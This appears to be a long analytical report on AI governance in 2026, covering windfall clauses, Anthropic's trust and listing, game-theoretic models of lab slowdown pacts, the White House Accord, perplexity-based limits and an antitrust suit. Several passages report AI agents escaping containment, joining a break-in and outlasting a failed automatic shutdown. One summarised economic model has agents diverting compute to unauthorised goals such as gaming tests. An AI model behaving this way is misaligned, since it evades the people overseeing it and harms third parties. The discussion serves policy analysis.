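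Unlike the public, Microsoft could enforce its contract, and it had the money and lawyers to do so. But it did not want to enforce the exclusion. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies also agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on technical progress. The parties to a contract can drop any term neither wants without the consent of the people it might have protected.

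### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general promise in *The Windfall Clause*. A developer would commit early to giving away part of any profits above a set fraction of the world's economic output. The share given away would rise with the profits. The table applies one possible schedule to a company that makes $3 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $100 trillion.

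| Band of yearly profit | Fraction of world output | Share given away | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | None | None |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $400 billion |
| Above $10 trillion | Above 10% | 50% | None, as profit stops at $3 trillion |

The company would give away $409 billion, or about 14 per cent of its profit. If it made $200 billion instead, it would give away only $1 billion.

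Signing early is cheap because few companies will ever owe anything. A start-up with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making $3 trillion a year would give up an expected $41 million a year, far in the future, and could win goodwill with staff and governments now. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected cost rises to $41 billion a year. Leading labs are no longer obscure start-ups. Anthropic was briefly worth over $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

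No major developer has publicly signed such a clause. Investors in an AI start-up are largely paying for the small chance of an enormous profit, so a clause that takes a fifth of that profit makes the shares harder to sell. The goodwill a developer would gain by signing is worth little while no rival has signed and few customers have heard of the idea. A lab may also expect governments to tax a windfall, and not want to pay twice.

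Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The fund's stake is a fixed fraction, so its share of a $200 billion profit would be $10 billion, ten times what the clause would take. Its share of a $3 trillion profit would be $150 billion, much less than the clause's $409 billion.

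The clause would do little to slow a race. Without it, the lab that can earn $1 trillion safely or gamble on $3 trillion would expect to earn more by gambling if the chance of success is above 33 per cent. With it, the lab keeps $991 billion if it is cautious and $2,591 billion if the gamble succeeds, so the chance must be above 38 per cent. The clause discourages some gambles because it takes a larger share of higher profits, whereas a flat percentage of all profits would leave the choice unchanged. Most of today's competition is over profits below $100 billion, where the clause takes nothing. It mainly determines who shares the profits if the race goes well.

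### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm, is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to strike this balance if their holding is large enough, and in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough. Outsiders affected by the company's conduct have no right to sue over this duty.

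The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, is supposed to make up for this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust first chose one of the company's five directors and was to gain a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It can now elect four of seven. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

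The trustees choose their own successors. As of October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can influence a risky release only through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

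Even the trust's board majority can lapse through neglect. A director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break ties.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders gained a claim on profits but very little power over the company.

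| Holder | What it decides |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| The seven founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote only on certain limited matters |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

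Anthropic tells public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust before the listing. The company's certificate did not include this power, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now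 overrule the trust.

If that is right, outside investors looking for higher profits cannot remove the trustees by themselves. But the trust could not easily restrain the founders. At OpenAI, staff overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, staff who sided with the founders in a similar dispute could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote. Many of them own shares, so they would have a financial interest in the outcome as well as views about safety.

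### What the filing tells investors about safety and profit

The first pages of the filing tell investors that directors must weigh other interests besides profit. Mowshowitz reads the rest as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also finds that the core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors who believe that will see a long delay as a threat to the company.

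Anthropic adds that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it has happened (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Advance notice to the trustees would be little help in that case. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to warn people who might buy shares, but it means that a listing does not make a company account for its externalities. Anthropic does so separately in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a self-assessment that ends with comments from the trust.

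Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic could probably afford a short pause. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private sale, on top of the roughly $131 billion it already had. Its contractual commitments for the year from 30 September are $70.7 billion. A longer pause would be harder to afford, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. If it does not pay for that computing, its suppliers have contractual rights whether or not their shares carry votes.

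Some investors would accept lower profits for more safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early backer of Anthropic, has worried publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). He had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's share structure protects the company from shareholders who want more caution as much as from those who want more profit.

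Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because of the work needed on safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The delay spares OpenAI some quarterly scrutiny while the industry discusses slowing down. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because a private company can train models just as fast as a public one, and OpenAI can list later.

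### When market prices restrain a misbehaving AI

Shareholders might still want safer AI for selfish reasons, since an AI system that misbehaves wastes computing power they have paid for. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models how far this self-interest protects everyone else.

The model contains many small firms. Each owner hands a fixed amount of computing capacity, A, to an AI agent, which puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task the owner never authorised. A coding agent might, for instance, spend computing power on passing its tests without producing software that works. The owner knows what the agent is like but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

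m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which rises more slowly as b grows. Diversion also makes a disaster that hits every firm more likely. If that disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of output, then m = 1 − q + ρq is the fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add no more to its score than it takes from expected profit.

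Prices restrain the agent through wages. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agent a reason to stop diverting. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in useful AI raises it by 0.3 per cent. If diversion halves the amount of useful AI, the profit from one more unit rises by about 19 per cent if wages are fixed and by about 62 per cent if they can fall.

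This works only if the agent cares about profit, and the risk of a shared disaster makes it less effective. Suppose a unit of computing would earn $10 in useful work, and the agent values the score from diverting it at $9. With no risk of disaster, the agent does the useful work. With a 20 per cent chance that a disaster destroys all output, useful work is worth only $8 on average, so the agent diverts the unit. That makes the disaster more likely, which makes useful work less attractive to every other agent. The same economy can therefore settle at either low or high diversion.

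Investors take a possible disaster into account when they value a firm, but each is too small to affect its probability. For example, 1,000 equal firms might face a disaster that would cost them $1 trillion in total. One firm can buy extra AI capacity that earns it $100,000 but raises the chance of disaster by one in a million. This adds $1 million to the firms' combined expected loss, but the buyer bears only $1,000 of that, so it buys the capacity. An investor who owned an equal share of all 1,000 firms would lose money from the purchase and oppose it. Large index funds are in roughly this position, but as holders of Anthropic's public shares they could not outvote its founders.

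In the model's one-sector version, Pinter finds conditions under which people would be better off if all firms together cut AI capacity slightly, though no firm would gain by cutting alone. The result can reverse with two sectors, because more AI in one sector can raise prices in the other and draw that sector's agents back to useful work. Spending more on checking the agents does not always help either, since better-behaved agents push wages up and make useful work less profitable. Moving money from new capacity into checking can help if firms do it together.

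Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values for the one-sector economy. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little added danger from the shared disaster for now, but their adverse scenarios allow for much larger losses. This is weak evidence about real companies, especially because AI systems supplied the estimates of how much AI systems misbehave.

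## The 2026 attempt by rival laboratories to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

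The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They asked nothing of their own employers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

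### Four rivals agree in nine hours

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July, made the subject more urgent. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents had escaped and hundreds had joined the attack. They had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

Amodei cited the incident in his essay of 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thought this had begun across the industry. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By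 2026 he believed an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, which was the only step it could take alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

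*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies, which came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but wrote that the details needed work. None of the three messages included a limit, a date or a penalty. Altman went a little further elsewhere, promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and saying that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

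### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

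The companies had no deadlines until December, when they agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan lists them.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards |
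| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check its progress |

Nothing on this list limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may train the next one. In the earlier example, a careful lab tests its models properly, and a slow lab also holds back their capabilities. Under the Accord, companies agree only to be careful, and each decides what that means. A company that hires an auditor by 31 December would break no promise even if the audit took years. A company that misses a deadline faces bad publicity and perhaps displeasure from the White House, but no fine.

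### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

The labs kept discussing the pace of AI development after the Accord. In October, Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

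Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

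Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Amodei had meanwhile turned to legislation, and in his November essay he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He and Altman both wanted a slower race, but by the end of November they had not agreed on a joint text.

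### What the companies actually did

| 2026 | What people said or promised | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Employees ask for tools to pace AI | OpenAI pauses training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run |
| September | Four leaders endorse pacing, and six companies sign the Accord | OpenAI stops work on its most capable models, and Anthropic suspends non-essential training |
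| October | Altman discusses three proposals with staff | METR evaluators start work inside Anthropic |
| November | OpenAI proposes limits, and Amodei proposes a law | OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress |
| Early December | The Accord's signatories agree on deadlines | Anthropic publishes its own figures on the same measure |

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent under test found a gap in a network filter and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for over two more hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It said it would resume after confirming the repair and running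 its own attacks on the system to look for other gaps.

ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to programmers kept running during the pause, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI therefore kept its current revenue but delayed its future models, and it later described the delay as "a real competitive cost". The same newspaper reported that Anthropic, after escapes of its own, had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

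These pauses show that a leading lab can stop its most advanced work at short notice and survive. They are weaker evidence that labs would keep a pact. OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own systems after an incident that had led to a Senate investigation of the company, and it alone decided when to restart. A lab in a pact would have to hold back because the others were doing so, even when its own systems seemed to work.

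The pauses did not stop overall AI progress either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in OpenAI's figures, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. He expects progress to keep accelerating.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Nobody can go to court to enforce an endorsement on social media. But labs compete for years, so each can punish a cheat by racing too. In the earlier table, two careful labs earn 6 each, two fast ones earn 3 each, and a fast lab with a careful rival earns 8. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast permanently. A lab that cheats gains 2 at first, earning 8 instead of 6, but loses 3 in every later round, earning 3 instead of 6.

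Whether this deters cheating depends on w, the weight the lab puts on a profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. A profit two rounds away has a weight of w², and all future rounds together have a weight of w/(1 − w). Staying careful pays if

3 × w/(1 − w) ≥ 2

which is true when w is at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4. If w is 0.5, for example, staying careful is worth 12 in total and cheating is worth 11. If w is 0.3, staying careful is worth 8.6 and cheating 9.3.

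The weight depends both on how much a lab values future profit and on how likely it thinks another round is. If a round lasts a year, a lab that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's and is certain the race will continue has a weight of 0.9, well above the 0.4 required. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance that the race will still be open next year, its weight falls to 0.36 and the promise fails. People who expect AI to become transformative very soon will therefore find it hard to make long promises to each other.

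Secrecy also raises the required weight, w. If rivals need a whole round to discover the cheating, the cheating lab earns 8 twice before they respond, and w must be at least 0.63. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay if they are allowed to tell the other labs what they find.

Carrying out the threat would also harm outsiders, because the labs do it by racing, and in the earlier example outsiders lose 20 whenever both labs go fast. They would lose as much if the pact collapsed after a false accusation as they would if it collapsed after real cheating.

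### A lead that lasts

The calculation assumes that rivals can respond on equal terms to a lab that cheats. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better successor that builds a better one still, might make that false. A few months of secret racing could leave the other labs unable to catch up, and the cheating lab would then earn more than 3 in later rounds even though every lab was racing.

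| Cheat's profit in each later round | Weight on the next round needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 6 or more | No weight is enough |

In the last row, the laboratory that cheats does at least as well in every later round as it would have done by keeping its promise, so retaliation does not leave it worse off. A large one-off gain is less dangerous to the pact than a modest lasting one. If cheating earned 20 in the first round but only 3 afterwards, a weight of 0.82 would still deter it.

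This strengthens the case for Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement. If a pact keeps every lead small enough for rivals to catch up, they can still punish a lab that cheats. The pact has to start early, because a lab that already expects a lasting lead has the least reason to sign.

### Paying a rival in technology

A lab that is behind may refuse any slowdown that keeps it behind. The leader could offer it money, but Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why it may not accept. Suppose a laggard is two years behind and can catch up only if the gap is no more than three years. The leader offers it $5 billion a year to stop racing. After a little over a year, the gap exceeds three years, so the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and turns the offer down. A single large payment at the start also fails unless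 a court will enforce the deal, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader instead share its discoveries with the laggard, which in return gives up the most dangerous line of research. If the leader shares each discovery once it is two years old, the laggard stays two years behind. The laggard can go back to racing whenever the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. The laggard also gets technology that the leader has already tested, and the two don't spend money discovering the same thing twice.

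In the model, two rivals accumulate knowledge at an uncertain rate. Some discoveries harm both of them, and whoever first builds transformative AI gains a prize while the other suffers a loss. When small advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a distant laggard to stay out. When those advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the leader will share only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, and sometimes the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large. Today's models already earn billions, so the second case probably describes frontier AI better. Such a pact would then suit labs that are fairly close together and do little for a company far behind.

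Stafford and Trager find that the pact can hold without perfect monitoring, even if each side is somewhat unsure whether the other is complying. They leave open how to measure a unit of research, which the labs would have to settle before they could say what each one owed.

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. They say about 40 countries could build a bomb and only nine have. Alliances also discouraged many of the others, and some critics think the civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons. That worry is greater for AI, because a method that improves a harmless model may improve a dangerous one just as much. The treaty is also an agreement between states. A company that shares its discoveries may be helping a competitor take its customers, so it has more to lose from such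 a bargain.

### When cooperation itself speeds development

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) examines a different danger in sharing. It starts from a 2025 model by Tan in which two labs decide when to launch an AGI. Suppose success would be worth $50 billion in total, with $40 billion going to the first lab to launch and $10 billion to the second. Launching costs the first lab $10 billion. There is also a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each lab $100 billion, whichever of them launched.

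On average, the first lab to launch loses $26 billion and the second loses $34 billion. If neither launched, they would lose nothing. Yet a lab that expects its rival to launch will try to go first, because it would rather lose $26 billion than $34 billion. A worse disaster would not change this incentive, since both labs suffer equally whoever causes it.

Kapelko proposes an independent matchmaker that pairs labs to share computing power, data and discoveries. Labs find such deals hard to arrange themselves, partly because they must reveal secrets before they can agree on terms. But sharing makes both partners stronger, so they launch sooner and leave less time for safety research.

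In the model, the chance of a safe launch after t years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ measures how fast the research progresses. If λ is 0.5, two years of research gives a 63 per cent chance. If cooperation brings the launch forward by six months, the chance falls to 53 per cent. If an unsafe launch would cause $1 trillion in damage, that adds about $105 billion to the expected damage. The matchmaker would charge the partners a fee equal to the added expected damage and spend it on safety research. The research would have to progress a third faster to reach a 63 per cent chance in 18 months.

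Kapelko assumes that large labs gain so much from cooperation that they would willingly pay. That is doubtful in this example, because few deals between labs would be worth $105 billion. If the labs declined to pay, nothing would speed up, but safety research would receive no money.

The scheme also depends on which safety research the money funds, because some of it makes models more capable too. Kapelko shows that if this effect is too strong, arranging more deals makes matters worse, however well the matchmaker is run. The same test applies to any cooperation among real labs. Sharing a method for monitoring agents could reduce the danger, while pooling computing power might bring it closer. Unlike Kapelko's matchmaker, Stafford and Trager's pact at least requires the laggard to give something up in exchange.

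### Measuring how capable a model is

Labs that agree to a limit need to measure it the same way. OpenAI's candidate measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The score is lower when the model gives the correct next token, a word or piece of a word, a higher probability. Developers first train a model to make these predictions on an enormous collection of writing, a stage known as pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

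OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from about 37 to over 45 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants the first limit to last until researchers have, for example, a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

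Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

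OpenAI's scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Gaming is easiest when labs measure differently. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, each with a total surprise of 12. A lab that splits the sentence into 12 tokens reports an average of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 15 reports 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting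 for this was not hard. They are right, because dividing the total by the number of letters instead of tokens gives both models the same score.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a lab could easily make its model predict text worse with little harm to the abilities the lab cares about. Davidmanheim accepts that this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to cheat. An outside tester could reduce the problem by choosing the text in secret, but would need access to the model before its later training.

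Kaplan's third objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if every lab is honest. A lab that cannot improve its pretraining will spend the money on whatever the rule leaves out. The limit could therefore push effort towards reinforcement learning, which already worries the labs. OpenAI paused that kind of training after the Hugging Face attack. However, Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and a combined limit would be harder to get round.

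Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the use of finished models. Outsiders can check a cap on computing power more easily, but labs keep learning to do more with the same amount. For that reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone.

Any fixed ceiling also disadvantages the leading lab most, because the others can catch up while it waits at the ceiling. If all labs slowed down by the same proportion, they would stay in the same order, but somebody would have to measure each lab's speed.

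### Developers outside the pact

Competitors who never agreed to the slowdown also limit how far it can go. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep up their normal speed, while American labs drop to half speed. After 18 months, the American labs have made nine months of progress and their lead is gone. Their safety researchers have had nine extra months, the same length as the original lead. A gentler slowdown would spread the same nine months over a longer period.

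If something also slowed Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed, the lead would last 36 months and the gain would double to 18 months. This is why Amodei combines pacing with controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But a lead disappears faster if rivals can steal or copy what the leaders discover. Stein-Perlman warns that a limit on finished models lets labs keep accumulating better methods in secret, and that theft of those methods could suddenly end the slowdown.

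Amodei also hopes for agreement with China and describes several levels. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a joint speed limit on self-improvement harder still. So far the two governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which could help each side learn about an accident but would not slow AI development.

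Developers of open-weight models, in China and elsewhere, are a separate problem. A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, and a pact cannot bind everyone who uses it. Open-weight models that stay well below the limit do not harm the agreement, since customers who want the best models will still go to its members. The agreement is in danger when open-weight models approach the limit, because its members would then be holding back products that outsiders could soon build.

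Microsoft and Amazon are not among the Accord's six signatories. Companies that rent out computing power could supply newcomers as well as established labs, so a binding pact would need some way to include these suppliers.

### Is coordination easier than people think?

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) suspects in *An easy coordination problem?* that people exaggerate these difficulties. Writing in April, five months before Amodei's essay, she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all described AI as a huge danger while claiming to be trapped in a race. She asks whether four of the most powerful and capable people in the world, if they met and agreed to pause, could really not win over the other people they needed or work out how to check compliance. She is equally unimpressed by the objection about China, and asks whether its leader is beyond reason or incentives, or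 cannot be contacted.

Events in September partly supported her view, since the four men agreed in public within nine hours, without a treaty or a new law. Tan's model also supports it, because in that model neither lab wants to launch if it can be sure that the other won't. A credible conversation between their leaders might be enough for labs in that position, but not for labs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather cheat on a rival that keeps its word.

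But Grace asks what would happen if the four wanted a mutual pause, and at least one of them does not. Amodei wants to go more slowly but thinks stopping would be a mistake. In the autumn, the labs stalled mostly over which limit, measure and checker to choose. They have different commercial interests in those choices as well as different opinions. These are ordinary negotiating problems, and eleven weeks is not long to solve them, so the failure to do so by December is only modest evidence against Grace.

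### Critics who see self-interest

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown would prove to be an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. Berkowitz also saw a motive in the timing. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. The companies may have preferred to slow down on their own terms rather than on his.

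The record is mixed by Sacks's test. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again within two weeks, at some loss to itself, but the labs did not adopt a common limit. The test is also a little unfair, because a company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. If it slows down alone, it is in the position of the careful lab that earns 2 while its rival earns 8.

An agreement between selfish labs could still be useful. In the earlier example, two labs that care only about profit agree to be careful, which spares outsiders most of the harm, but they have no reason to slow down. Labs acting out of self-interest would therefore probably sign an agreement much like the Accord, with testing and audits but no limit on capability. OpenAI's proposal would go further if it set a numerical limit and a penalty for exceeding it. A lab that accepted a limit low enough to delay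 its next model would give better evidence of its motives than any essay could. The limit would also make customers wait for better models, and an antitrust lawsuit has already challenged the slowdown.

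## The antitrust case against the slowdown

Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than each would alone. A pact among AI developers to slow down could violate this rule, even if their only motive is safety. Amodei recognized this problem in his September essay and asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, on 18 September 2026, a group of AI subscribers sued.

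### What the subscribers allege

Four named plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They allege that the companies did most of their coordinating on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement for AI*, 2026).

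The plaintiffs claim they are harmed because slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 per cent less to them. Together they lose $120 million a year. US law triples antitrust damages, which brings the total to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four companies. That company could not make the others pay a share.

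Such a loss would be hard to prove. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the models would otherwise have improved even faster. But a court can forbid an illegal agreement before it does any damage.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. No ruling had been reported by early December.

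### Did the four companies agree to anything?

The Sherman Act, a federal antitrust law of 1890, makes it illegal under Section 1 for separate companies to agree to restrain trade. A lab that slows down on its own does not break this law, even if its rivals then slow down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike for reasons of their own.

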